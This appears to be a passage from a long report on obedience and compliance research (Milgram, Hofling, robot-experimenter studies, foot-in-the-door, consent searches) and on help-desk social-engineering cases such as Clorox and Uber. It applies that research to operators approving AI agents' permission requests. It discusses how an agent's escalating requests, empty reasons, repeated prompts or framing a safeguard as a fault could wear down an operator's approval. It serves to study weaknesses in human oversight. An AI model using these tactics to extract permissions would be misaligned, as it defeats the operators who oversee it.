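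Disagreement also lowered obedience sharply. When two colleagues walked out, nine in ten participants stopped too, and when two experimenters contradicted each other, four in five did. Colleagues who urged the participant on made much less difference, though obedience was already high. Burger found a weaker effect of dissent, with 63% of participants still ready to pass 150 volts after watching another person refuse. He used one refuser rather than two, so the findings don't necessarily conflict, but they don't support the idea that one dissenting colleague is always enough.

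The obedience rate also fell when the experimenter was absent. *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) reports the same pattern in a newer experiment at SWPS University in Poland, where a nearby experimenter raised obedience and a nearby learner lowered it. It is unclear whether an AI agent would affect operators more like a present experimenter or an absent one. It has no body in the room, but it is on the operator's screen for hours and responds at once to every refusal.

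### Whether people believed it, and whether they were obeying

Critics have long doubted that Milgram's participants believed the set-up. If many of them guessed that nobody was getting hurt, their willingness to continue shows little about how people act when the harm is real. Haslam and colleagues acknowledge that many participants seemed sceptical and that Milgram described some versions in his notes as hard to take seriously. Recordings also show that the experimenter often went beyond the four phrases he was supposed to use.

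*Manufacturing Pessimism* cites archival research suggesting that Milgram repeatedly adjusted his procedure until it produced high rates of compliance. This is a good reason not to treat the 65% compliance rate as a measure of human nature. The objection matters less for safeguards, because an attacker can also keep adjusting a request until it works.

Two kinds of study address doubts about whether participants believed the harm was real. Hofling's nurses didn't know they were in an experiment and had no reason to think the patient was an actor. More recently, Emilie Caspar and her colleagues have run experiments without deception. *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, by Le and Caspar, describes one in which a participant is ordered to give another real, mildly painful shocks. People do obey in such experiments, so disbelief can't fully explain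 obedience. But the shocks have to be mild for ethical reasons, which lowers the stakes. Some participants in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, an earlier study with the same method, said they had obeyed because the pain was tolerable.

Psychologists also disagree about why participants continued. Milgram thought they had entered an "agentic state", in which they saw themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer felt responsible. Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher argue instead for "engaged followership", in which participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the scientific purpose. *Shock Treatment* makes this case partly from history. Closer study showed that Adolf Eichmann, whom Hannah Arendt portrayed as an unthinking bureaucrat, was a zealous and inventive believer.

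Some experimental evidence supports engaged followership. Reicher, Haslam and a colleague asked people to rate how strongly a participant would identify with the experimenter in 15 versions of Milgram's experiment, and obedience was higher in the versions with higher ratings. When participants in *A novel experimental approach* explained why they had obeyed, they mentioned helping science 31 times out of 70.

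Le and Caspar tested the idea directly and found no support for it. They divided participants by how strongly they identified with the experimenter, and the two groups refused harmful orders at similar rates. Several earlier studies by Caspar and others had also failed to find a reliable link. These results don't quite contradict Reicher and Haslam's, because Le and Caspar compared individuals in a single situation, while Reicher and Haslam compared situations. A shared purpose could make people more likely to obey in one situation than in another without predicting which individuals will obey.

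The two explanations predict different things about AI. Milgram's agentic state requires someone in charge, and the operator is in charge of the AI agent, so his account predicts that operators will defer to it little. Haslam and Reicher's engaged followership requires only a shared goal. Marta wanted the pricing program repaired, and the agent seemed to be working toward that too. If Haslam and Reicher are right, the operators most likely to go along with an agent are the conscientious ones who care about finishing the job. The evidence so far doesn't settle which account is correct.

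### When a robot gives the order

Researchers began putting robots in the experimenter's place in the early 2010s. *Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which participants had to rename computer files by hand, in batches that grew from 10 to 5,000. The experimenter was either a person in a lab coat or Nao, a small humanoid robot with a childlike appearance. When participants wanted to stop, the experimenter used phrases modelled on Milgram's to press them to continue. Over 80 minutes, 86% obeyed the human and 46% obeyed the robot.

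Many of those who obeyed the robot argued with it first. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the researchers as saying that people may think an unusual request is a malfunction, or may treat a person behind the robot as the real authority. Both reactions could occur with AI agents. An operator who thinks an odd request is a bug may refuse it, but may also fail to report it as suspicious. An operator unsure about a request may reason that the company chose the agent, so somebody must have decided it was safe.

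Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, extended the experiment to machines of other shapes. In their study, 38% of participants obeyed a disc-shaped robot and 50% obeyed a device resembling a computer server. The researchers found no significant effect of the machine's body, and they suggest that the authority people attribute to it matters more. People therefore wouldn't necessarily be less likely to obey a coding agent because it has no body.

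A robot got as many people to obey as a human did in a version of Milgram's experiment. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), either a professor or a robot ordered participants to give shocks to a learner. The participants didn't know that the learner was an actor. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 18 of 20 people in each group pressed all ten switches, and that the others refused between the seventh and the ninth.

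The identical figures are weak evidence that the true rates are equal, because with only 20 people per group they could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. The procedure also ended at 150 volts, so participants never had to go beyond the point where Milgram's participants were most likely to refuse. Because 90% obeyed the human, the study could hardly have detected higher obedience to a robot. The result does rule out the idea that people generally ignore a machine's order to hurt someone.

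A relationship with the victim may lower the obedience rate even in this shortened procedure. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), 36 of 40 people who only tested the learner pressed all ten switches. Grzyb and Dolinski had expected fewer people to do so after first teaching the learner the material, and the results partly supported this.

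In other comparisons between humans and machines, the results vary with the task. Haring and colleagues had participants practise a dull task, spotting targets on radar images. Those with a human coach continued for an average of about 28 minutes after they first wanted to stop, while those with a robot coach continued for about 10. Schneeberger and colleagues (2019) gave people up to 18 increasingly embarrassing tasks, such as galloping like a horse. About 45% completed all of them, whether the instructions came from an animated character on a screen or from a person on a video call. Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, also used boring work and again found considerable obedience to a humanoid robot.

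So people sometimes obey machines less than they obey other people, particularly when the work is tedious, but they still often obey them. The order is conspicuous in all these experiments because participants know they would rather stop. An operator who approves a routine-looking change usually has no such reluctance to overcome. The advantage humans had over machines in the boredom experiments may therefore matter less for small enabling actions, where agreeing is often the quickest way to get back to work.

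Robinette and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot's guidance, which is closer to advice than to an order. A robot led participants to a meeting room, making obvious mistakes on the way for about half of them. Smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit, and all 26 participants, including those who had just seen it make mistakes, followed its directions instead of leaving the way they had come in.

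In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Science in Poland reports that most people followed this suggestion too. Robinette and colleagues say only that most people did not leave by the way they had come in, which could include some who stood still.

Psychologists call undue reliance on a machine's advice automation bias. Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners, many of whom were more willing to trust a tool that had worked well for them. The evacuation experiment suggests that people don't always trust a machine less after it performs badly, at least when they are under pressure and it seems to have information they lack. The analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial weren't in danger, but they too mostly accepted their coding agent's choices. That trial is closer to an operator's work than any of the robot experiments, in which the machines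 used set phrases and couldn't tailor a reason to the person hesitating.

### What an operator shares with a nurse

Dr Smith had two advantages in Hofling's study, his seniority and a job in which ordering medicine is normal, and the study didn't test them separately. A coding agent has only the second kind of advantage. It has no rank, but requesting permissions is a normal part of its role. Milgram's data suggest that rank matters less than people assume. When the experimenter left and put an apparent fellow volunteer in charge, 11 of 20 participants still went to 450 volts. Saunderson and Nejat (2021) found that a robot was better at getting people to change their answers when it acted as their peer than when it controlled their rewards and penalties. Operators don't have to be afraid of an agent for its requests to work.

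Staff in simulated medical emergencies have also gone along with orders they had good reason to question. Violato describes an experiment by Sydor and colleagues in which trainee anaesthetists read that a patient, a Jehovah's Witness, had refused all blood products. During the operation a senior colleague ordered blood, and most of the trainees gave it. A strict team hierarchy made no difference.

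The requester's manner has had mixed effects. In an experiment by Barzallo Salazar and colleagues, medical students were more likely to object to a mistake if the surgeon had begun by encouraging them to speak up. Friedman and colleagues found no such difference between doctors with an open style and those with a strict one. An agent that invites its operator to object may therefore get more objections, but the evidence is too weak to rely on.

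Familiarity probably matters more, and operators may be losing it. Someone who approves changes to code they wrote is like a nurse with Valium, because they know what a normal change looks like and what a bad one would do. As agents take over more of the work, operators increasingly approve changes to programs that they haven't read and that were written by the agent asking for approval. They are then closer to the nurse with Astroten, who had only the label to go by, and the agent may also have written the description they rely on.

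Colleagues are a less dependable safeguard than Rank and Jacobson's study suggests. Delaloye and colleagues gave 48 teams a simulated child to resuscitate and had an actor playing a senior doctor order a drug incorrectly. Half the teams followed the order. They were more likely to do so when members didn't challenge one another effectively and when the doctor behaved more hierarchically. Unlike Rank and Jacobson's nurses, who could leave the telephone and ask someone who hadn't heard the order, these teams had to decide in front of the person who gave it, with a patient apparently dying.

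Mistakes can also come from colleagues. Kaba and Beran put nursing and medical students in groups with three actors and had everyone take a simulated patient's vital signs. When the actors reported false readings, some of the students did too, nursing students more often than medical students. In a related experiment, medical students answered fewer questions correctly when they could see three other people's wrong answers. An organisation that has two operators approve each sensitive request would do better to collect their decisions separately, so that the second can't copy the first.

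How soon a colleague objects can matter as much as whether anyone objects at all. Calhoun and colleagues ran three simulations in which a team leader recommended a drug that would probably have killed the patient. In one, the charge nurse objected at once and the team avoided the error. In another, a junior doctor objected successfully, but late enough to set back the patient's treatment. In the third, nobody objected and the simulated patient died.

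## Small requests that make larger ones easier

The foot-in-the-door effect, which Milgram's experiments did not test, got its name from a 1966 study by the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser. Residents of Palo Alto, California, who were first asked a small favor were much more likely to agree to a large one later. Later researchers have mostly found a much smaller effect, and sometimes none.

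### The household inspection and the garden sign

In the first experiment, the researchers telephoned 156 housewives chosen at random from the directory. They told each woman that a consumer group wanted to send five or six men into her home for two hours to count and classify her household products. One group heard only this request. The others had received a call from the same organisation three days earlier.

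| First call | Agreed to the inspection |
|---|---|
| Asked to answer questions about soap, and the caller put them | 53% |
| Asked to answer questions, but the caller put none | 33% |
| Heard about the organisation, with no request | 28% |
| No first call | 22% |

About a third of the women refused the soap questions, and none of those later accepted the inspection. Freedman and Fraser included them in the 53%. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close reading of the paper, points out that agreement was therefore higher among women who had said yes the first time. It works out at roughly 79%. But the 53% is the fairer figure to compare with the 22%, because the 79% leaves out the least helpful women in one group while the 22% includes their counterparts in the other.

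In the second experiment, researchers went door to door asking people in five groups to put up a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign that would hide most of the front of their house for seven to ten days. Two weeks earlier, a different researcher had made a small request of four of the groups.

| First request | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|
| Display a three-inch safe-driving sign | 19 of 25 (76%) |
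| Sign a petition for safe driving | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Display a three-inch "Keep California Beautiful" sign | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Sign a petition to keep California beautiful | 9 of 19 (47%) |
| None | 4 of 24 (17%) |

The 76% figure became famous. A W. W. Norton textbook compares it with the 17% and adds that "virtually all" of the group had agreed to the small sign. Macmillan Learning could not find that claim in the original paper, which reports only that the groups accepted their first requests at similar rates. The other three groups, which get less attention, were almost 30 points below the 76%.

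The responses within each group were also less independent than they appear in the table. Freedman and Fraser assigned whole blocks to each condition, so neighbours got the same first request. If people on one block were unusually obliging, or talked to each other about the sign, that would affect their group's result.

### Why one yes might lead to another

Psychologists have proposed several explanations, which differ in what they predict when the second request comes from someone else or concerns another matter.

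| Explanation | Someone else asks | The request concerns another matter |
|---|---|---|
| Self-perception: people conclude from agreeing that they are the kind of person who helps | The effect survives | It survives if the new self-image is broad enough |
| Consistency: people want their actions to fit together | It survives, unless they only want to look consistent to the first person | It weakens |
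| Relationship: the first contact creates trust or a sense of obligation | It disappears | It survives |

The result of the sign experiment is hard to explain by a relationship with the person asking, because the second researcher acted as though he had no connection to the first. In the telephone experiment, merely hearing about the organisation made little difference. A wish to be consistent about road safety can't explain why people who had signed a petition about California's beauty so often accepted the driving sign. It might explain why the matching small sign did best, but Seligman and colleagues (1976), in *Compliance in the foot-in-the-door technique as a function of issue similarity*, varied whether the two requests concerned the same issue and found no effect on compliance.

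Freedman and Fraser favoured the explanation that people judge their own character from what they do, an idea that Daryl Bem developed into a general theory of self-perception. If this is right, an obvious outside reason for agreeing should weaken the effect. Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir tested this in 1979 by asking people for a five-minute telephone interview and later for a 25-minute one. Of those who had given the short interview without pay, 64% agreed to the long one, compared with 45% of people who were asked only for the long one and 33% of those promised $1.50 for the short one.

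Giving a good reason for a small request, like paying for it, can make it less effective at easing later ones. In 1975 Seymour Uranowitz asked women in supermarkets to watch his shopping while he looked for something he had lost. Shortly afterwards, another experimenter dropped a parcel in front of them. When the lost item had been a dollar bill, 80% of the women pointed out the parcel. When it had been a wallet, 45% did, not far above the 35% of women who hadn't been asked for help first. Presumably the women told about the wallet thought they had helped because losing one is serious. An agent that explains its first request well may therefore gain less from it later, even if the explanation gets that request approved.

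Robert Rittle proposed in 1981 that helping someone mainly changes how risky helping seems. People in his experiment who had just helped a child with a vending machine rated their own altruism only slightly higher than other participants rated theirs, but they were clearly less inclined to think that helping a stranger might lead to trouble. This explanation fits an operator better than self-perception does, because someone who approves a command and sees nothing go wrong can worry less about the next one without changing how they see themselves.

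### How large the effect is

*Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman and colleagues, 1983) combined the experiments that had followed the original. The average effect was small, and nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite effect. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) estimated a correlation of only 0.17 between receiving a small first request and agreeing to the large one, even under optimal conditions. An effect of that size would raise agreement to the household inspection from 22% to about 37%, and to the garden sign from 17% to about 31%.

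Those are still increases of about 15 percentage points, which would be useful to an attacker, but they are far below 53% and 76%. Dillard and colleagues also found that the topic had to be prosocial, such as a charity or public safety, and that the effect depended on whether the first request came with an incentive. The time between the requests made no difference.

Jerry Burger argued in a 1999 review that several processes operate at once when a small request precedes a larger one, and that they can work against each other. Starting with a small request works better when people carry it out instead of merely agreeing to it, and when the larger request continues it. It works less well when people get paid, and it can also make them feel pushed and resist.

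Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, found that a small request can make people less likely to agree to a larger one. In their experiment, the larger request came either immediately after the small one or two days later, and from either the same person or a different one. When the same person made both requests without a delay, people agreed to the larger one less often than a control group that heard only that request. In the other three combinations, they agreed more often than the control group.

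An AI agent usually asks again immediately and is always the same requester, so on this evidence its small requests might make operators more resistant. However, in 1978 Peter Reingen got more donations on a university campus by first asking students a few survey questions in the same conversation. In *Fund-Raising on the Web*, a 2001 study of 1,008 people on email lists, the requests came from a charity's website instead of a person. Visitors who first saw a page with a petition were more likely to comply with the donation request on the next page. Making two requests in a row can therefore work, even when no person makes them, at least for a good cause.

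The household inspection experiment has not replicated well. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, repeated it in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the small request helped in Ukraine but not in Poland, and by 2013 it made no significant difference in either country. Compliance also dropped over the decade. Most people may now find it unthinkable to let a group of unknown men search their house, in which case no preliminary call could do much. The technique might still work for requests people find reasonable.

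### Changing the terms, and starting too high

A person can also get agreement to a request before revealing everything it involves, as when a car dealer agrees a price and then raises it. Psychologists call this the low-ball technique. Burger and Caputo (2015) note that the literature usually presents it as dependable, although not all studies find the effect. The same situation can easily arise in software work without anyone intending it. An operator approves a repair, the agent discovers halfway through that it needs wider access, and refusing that access would mean abandoning the half-finished job.

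In the door-in-the-face technique, the asker begins with a request so large that almost everyone refuses, then makes the smaller request they wanted granted. Robert Cialdini and colleagues introduced it in 1975, and Genschow, Westfal and colleagues replicated their result with 410 people in Cologne (*Does social psychology persist over half a century?*). The average effect is again small. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) reports a correlation of 0.126 between using the technique and people agreeing to the request. The correlation with people doing what was asked was 0.052, which was not statistically significant.

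Someone who promises a favour can change their mind or forget before doing it, but an operator answering an approval prompt agrees and acts with the same click. The larger of the two correlations may therefore be the relevant one.

### Reasons that explain nothing

An agent's request nearly always comes with a reason, and for a small favour the reason may not have to be good. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Ellen Langer and colleagues had experimenters approach 120 people who were about to use a photocopier and ask to go first. Some experimenters gave no reason, some said they were in a rush, and others said "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone using a photocopier. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

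| Reason | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| In a rush | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but no better than giving no reason for a large one. Langer concluded that people follow a familiar script, agreeing to requests that come with a reason, until the effort involved makes them think about the request.

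The famous gap between 60% and 93% is a difference of five people, and Fisher's exact test gives it a p-value of about 0.08. Valerie Folkes partly repeated the experiment in 1985 and found people more attentive than Langer had supposed. They were less willing to give way when the asker could control the reason, such as not wanting to wait, than when the asker couldn't. So people probably hear the reason, although they may not examine it closely when agreeing is little trouble.

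Langer measured the size of a favour by how much it inconvenienced the person granting it. By that measure almost every approval prompt is a small favour, since agreeing takes one click and refusing may mean spending an hour doing the work another way. The measure leaves out any damage that might follow. If people think carefully about a request only when agreeing is inconvenient, operators will give too little thought to requests that deserve their full attention.

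### Why people expect more refusals than they get

People underestimate how often others will agree even to ordinary favours, so someone who hears about a weakened safeguard afterwards is likely to think that a sensible operator would have refused. In *If you need help, just ask*, Flynn and Lake (2008) asked participants to predict how strangers would respond to requests, then sent them out to make those requests. In one study, participants expected to approach about 20 people to get five questionnaires filled in, but needed to approach only about 10. Across the first three of the paper's six studies, people underestimated compliance by as much as 50%. Flynn and Lake attributed the error to askers overlooking how hard it is to say no, which the person being asked feels keenly.

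People also underestimate how often others will agree to requests they ought to refuse. Zhao and Epley, in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, cite an experiment in which participants asked strangers to vandalise a library book and were refused less often than they expected.

Sommers and Bohns, in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), tested a request closer to giving up a safeguard. In two laboratory studies, they asked 209 people to unlock their phones and hand them to an experimenter, who would search them while the owner waited in another room. In the first study 100 of 103 people (97%) handed over their phones, and in the second 90% did. Another 194 people predicted whether a reasonable person would agree. According to the digital rights group EFF, 86% of these forecasters in the first study and 88% in the second predicted a refusal.

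The gap slightly overstates the forecasters' error, because the two percentages measure different things. A forecaster who thinks that 40% of people would agree should answer that a typical person would refuse. *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024) reports three more studies, including one in which forecasters estimated a percentage. Their average guess was 44%, while the true rate was 95%, according to *Citizens found to often act against self-interest in granting police consent* (Greco, 2024). Even people who had just faced the request guessed only 67%. One of the three studies offered forecasters a bonus for accuracy, and they still guessed too low.

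In the second of the 2019 studies, the experimenter told people they could refuse. This did not significantly reduce compliance, and it did not make people feel freer to say no. Sommers and Bohns think people agree for social reasons, so telling them their rights doesn't address the cause. If they are right, the refuse button on every approval prompt does little by itself to help an operator who feels awkward about holding up the work.

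That awkwardness may be weaker on a screen. In *Ask in Person*, Roghanizad and Bohns found that people who emailed requests to strangers overestimated how many would comply. But an email from a stranger is easy to ignore, whereas an agent that needs permission stops working until someone answers. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so they don't seem to find its written requests hard to grant.

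Newark, Flynn and Bohns suspected that people wrongly expect someone who has refused one request to refuse the next. The discomfort of refusing could build up and make a second refusal harder than the first. A security team should therefore be careful about assuming that an operator who has refused an agent once will keep refusing it.

### The third permission

Suppose Deniz runs the appointment system for a group of dental clinics, and an AI agent is clearing up duplicate patient records. In the morning it asks to read the patient table, then to merge duplicates in a test copy, and she agrees to both. That afternoon it asks for standing permission to merge duplicates in the live table without checking each pair with her. If she agrees, nobody will catch a wrong merge before it puts one patient's allergies in another patient's record.

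The table applies the effects from the experiments to an invented starting point, in which 30% of operators would grant the standing permission if it were the agent's first request. For the two original experiments, it multiplies the odds of agreement by the factor Freedman and Fraser observed, about 4 for the inspection and 16 for the matching sign.

| Evidence applied to the third request | Operators who would grant it |
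|---|---|
| No effect of the earlier requests | 30% |
| Average effect under good conditions (Dillard and colleagues) | about 47% |
| Household inspection | about 63% |
| Matching small sign | about 87% |
| Same requester, no delay (Chartrand and colleagues) | below 30% |

The later evidence supports only a modest rise in Deniz's chance of saying yes, not the near-automatic agreement that the textbook version predicts. Even the modest rise may not apply to her. She is doing paid work rather than helping a charity, and she had a good reason to grant the first two permissions, so she has little cause to see herself as a person who says yes to agents. The same agent has also asked three times in four hours. But she carried out the earlier requests and the third continues them, which makes the technique stronger according to Burger's review. A reasonable guess is that the effect of the two small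 permissions on her chance of saying yes lies somewhere between a drop of a few percentage points and a rise of 15 or so.

That guess covers only the psychological effect of having agreed before. Deniz also learned something about the agent by granting the two permissions, because she saw it merge test records correctly. A woman in Palo Alto who answered questions about soap learned nothing about the men who wanted to search her cupboards. Deniz can reasonably trust the agent somewhat more after a good test, but she could trust it too much, because a morning's test may not include the rare pair of patients who share a name and a birthday.

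Little is known about how the effect develops over a longer series, since most experiments stop at two requests. A few have placed two small requests before the large one, and in one, the technique worked best when both small requests cast the person in the same role. That hints that earlier agreements can add up, but over a longer series the effect might keep growing, level off after the first agreement, or give way to irritation by the tenth request. By comparison, Marta answered sixty prompts in three days, and the people who pressed the maintainer of xz Utils, a widely used compression tool, were part of a campaign that lasted more than two years.

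## Help desks that reset credentials for intruders

On 11 August 2023, someone called the help desk of Clorox, a US maker of cleaning products, posing as an employee who needed a password. According to Clorox, the staff reset it and then granted seven more requests over several calls without checking the caller's identity. Clorox had to take its systems offline and pause manufacturing. Cognizant, an IT services company, had run the help desk for more than a decade, and Clorox sued it for $380 million in July 2025.

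### The calls as Clorox describes them

Clorox says it had told the help desk never to reset anyone's credentials without first verifying their identity. From January 2023, staff were supposed to use MyID, a tool that verified employees and let them reset their own passwords. If MyID was unavailable, staff had to ask for the caller's username and the name of the caller's manager. They also had to email the employee and the manager about a reset.

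The table traces the calls using The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, which draws on the court documents. Okta is a service that manages employees' logins to many programs.

| Request the staff granted | What it gave the intruder |
|---|---|
| Reset an employee's Okta password | A working password for the employee's account |
| Reset the password for the company's private network | A way to connect from outside |
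| Reset the employee's second proof of identity for Microsoft programs | A way past the check that stops someone who has only a password |
| Reset the same second proof again (second call) | The same |
| Reset the Okta credentials again (third call) | The same account, renewed |
| Change the phone number that receives login codes | Codes sent to a number of the intruder's choice |
| Reset the second proofs for Okta and Microsoft for another employee, who worked in IT security (two requests) | An account with privileged access to the network |

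Clorox says that nobody checked the caller's identity during the calls about the first employee, and that nobody sent the emails. It says the intruder used the same tactics for the second employee. Clorox noticed the intrusion after three hours, too late to contain it.

Skipping the emails may have mattered as much as skipping the questions. A well-prepared caller might have passed Clorox's fallback check, since a manager's name is easy to find. The Cyber Safety Review Board (2023), a US panel of government and industry experts, found that the extortion group Lapsus$ and similar groups researched their targets' departments and the answers to security questions before asking support desks for resets. But an email to the manager would have reached someone who could ask the real employee about the reset.

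The intruder reported every safeguard that blocked them to the help desk as a technical fault. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes a transcript in which the caller complains of being unable to connect without a password, and the worker replies, "So let me provide the password to you OK?" A real employee who was locked out would have made the same complaint. An AI agent that reports a permission blocking its work puts its operator in a similar position, because a working safeguard can look just like a setting that needs fixing.

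### What is established and what is alleged

Nobody seems to dispute the attack itself. Clorox told regulators about it in August 2023, went back to processing orders by hand and could not keep shops supplied. By early October, its shares had lost 20% since the news broke (Compoli, 2023, *A cyberattack on Clorox has investors so worried that shares have tumbled*). Sales volume over the six months after the attack was 6% lower.

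Clorox's account of the phone calls is still an allegation. Its lawyer says recordings captured everything, but the complaint contains only three partial transcripts, and according to Insurance Journal, an outside expert cautioned that a fair assessment would need the full ones. Clorox chose the excerpts, and because it is suing the contractor, it has little reason to include a call in which the worker did ask for identification.

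The $380 million is also Clorox's own figure. The company says it spent $49 million on repairs and lost hundreds of millions in business, and it wants punitive damages as well. Its insurers have paid about $100 million.

Sources disagree about whether the criminal group Scattered Spider carried out the attack on Clorox. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) attributes the attack to Scattered Spider, and BeyondMachines' *Clorox sues Cognizant over 2023 cyberattack* adds that the group claimed responsibility. But The Record found that no group had claimed responsibility, and SecurityWeek describes the link to Scattered Spider as unconfirmed.

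Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had reasonably performed, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It called Clorox's own security system inept. In these statements, Cognizant disputed whose job it was to stop an intruder, not whether its staff had reset the credentials. The same question can arise between a company that deploys an AI agent and the vendor that supplies it.

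Clorox sued Cognizant for breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith and fair dealing, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. In March, Atkins (2026) reported in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* that a California judge had dismissed the misrepresentation claim but let most of the suit proceed. That ruling doesn't establish that Clorox's account is true, and there seems to have been no verdict or settlement by early December 2026.

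Cognizant's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its financial report for the first quarter, describes several legal disputes individually but not this one. The company may therefore expect to pay far less than $380 million, a sum equal to about 45% of its operating income for that quarter.

### Why help-desk work invites the mistake

Help desk staff are under pressure to please callers and close requests quickly, according to a BeyondMachines commentary on the case. A reset takes seconds, while an identity check makes the call longer and may annoy the caller. Hofling's nurses said doctors' annoyance was one reason they did what they were told.

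Experience can also lead staff to believe that the identity check is pointless. Suppose a help desk handles 1,000 resets a month, one of the callers is an intruder, and 2% of genuine callers fail the check, perhaps because they have forgotten an employee number or just changed managers. About 20 genuine employees will then fail for every intruder who does. A worker who waives the check whenever a caller fails it will be right about 95% of the time, and may never learn that one of the callers was an intruder.

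Telling staff the rules again would not change those odds. Clorox says its help-desk manager met weekly with the managers of Cognizant's team to discuss procedures. If so, Cognizant's managers knew the procedures, but their staff still did not follow them. Some of the tax agency's employees also knew they were breaking a rule when they changed their passwords.

Outsourcing adds to the problem because the client bears most of the loss when a contractor's worker makes a mistake. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers targeted outsourcing companies because they could reach many clients through one company. Clients did not always include these contractors in their risk planning.

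### Requests that repeat and repairs that aren't repairs

In September 2022, an intruder broke into Uber by repeatedly trying to log in with a contractor's password. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought the password after malware stole it from the contractor's own device. Each attempt sent the contractor a request for approval. The contractor did not approve at first, which kept the attacker out, but eventually accepted one.

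Security specialists call this technique multi-factor authentication (MFA) fatigue. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers sometimes sent the requests late at night. In a few cases, they also posed as the help desk in chat messages and encouraged the employee to approve.

Someone who refuses almost every request is still vulnerable to repeated attempts. A person with a 2% chance of accepting any one request has about a 64% chance of accepting at least one of 50. The chance could be higher if the requests wear the person down, or lower if they make the person suspicious enough to call the security team.

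The Uber contractor was asked to approve logins they had not started, so every request was a sign that something was wrong. An operator may lack that clue, because an AI agent often has a legitimate reason to ask again. In both cases, though, accepting is a relief because it stops the interruptions, and most participants in the *Options, Not Clicks* study admitted choosing "Always Allow" for that reason.

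It is less certain how far the Uber attacker got. *Massive Data Breach at Uber* (Schneier, 2022) includes a comment from Sam Curry, a security engineer who had corresponded with the person claiming responsibility, calling it "a total compromise". Uber later acknowledged that the attacker had gained elevated permissions on several internal tools and downloaded internal messages and some finance information. Uber said it had found no sign that the attacker reached the systems that run its apps or sensitive user data. Curry was relying at least partly on the intruder, who may have exaggerated. Uber had an interest in reassuring its customers and had not finished investigating.

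ClickFix lures, which have spread since 2024, get people to carry out the technical step themselves. A web page shows a fake error message or a fake test that the visitor is human, and presents a command as the way to fix the problem or pass the test. Running the command puts malicious software on the visitor's computer. The Twente callers used much the same pretext when they offered to fix a spam problem. The Cyber Safety Review Board also found that attackers persuaded employees to download tools that gave the attackers remote access to their computers.

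ClickFix doesn't require a conversation, so an attacker can show the same false repair to a very large number of people and profit even if few comply. AI agents make similar requests for good reasons. A coding agent that lacks permission to run a command, for example, may ask its operator to run it instead. The operator then takes the step that the safeguard was meant to keep from the agent, and in most cases the command really will be a repair.

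### The refusals that nobody counts

Known intrusions show that employees sometimes let attackers in outside experiments, but not how often, because failed attempts seldom leave a public record. If a caller hangs up when asked for an employee number, the help-desk worker may not realise that an attack has failed. Twenty known break-ins could mean that attackers called 25 help desks and succeeded at 80% of them, or called 2,000 and succeeded at 1%.

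The Cyber Safety Review Board had unusually good access, drawing on nearly 40 organisations and individuals, but it could not work out how often Lapsus$ succeeded. The only targeted organisations it approached were ones that had already disclosed something publicly, and some of them declined to take part. The board established that Lapsus$ sometimes failed, but to calculate a success rate it would also have needed to hear from organisations where an employee said no and nothing further happened.

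Companies also conceal successful attacks, and the board describes underreporting as chronic, so the known cases leave out an unknown number of both successes and refusals. The eight requests that Clorox says its help desk granted don't establish a compliance rate of 100%. They came from one intruder, possibly through very few workers, and are public only because the attack succeeded.

The attackers' choice of method is some evidence that asking works. The groups the board studied used social engineering extensively, and researchers did not see them exploit any previously unknown software flaws. They would presumably have stopped asking if it never worked, but a telephone call costs almost nothing, so even a low success rate could make it worthwhile. The tax agency's calls remain better evidence of the actual success rate than any of these intrusions.

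The two cases also show that one small mistake can start an intrusion, and that the remaining safeguards determine how much harm follows. The Uber contractor's one approval let the attacker in, but the wider permissions came from other employees' accounts. At Clorox, the intruder obtained privileged access only after going on to target the employee in IT security.

### What organisations changed

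The Cyber Safety Review Board published its advice in August 2023, the month of the Clorox attack. It urged organisations to stop using text messages and voice calls as a second proof of identity and to adopt passwordless logins that meet the FIDO2 standard. Users normally have to confirm these logins on a device at hand, so an attacker elsewhere can't keep sending approval requests until the user accepts one. The board also recommended that companies write security requirements into their contracts and hold outsourcers to standards similar to their own.

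Uber made employees prove their identity again before it restored their access to internal tools. It also added monitoring and began tightening its multi-factor authentication rules. It announced these steps within days of the attack, before it could know whether they would help.

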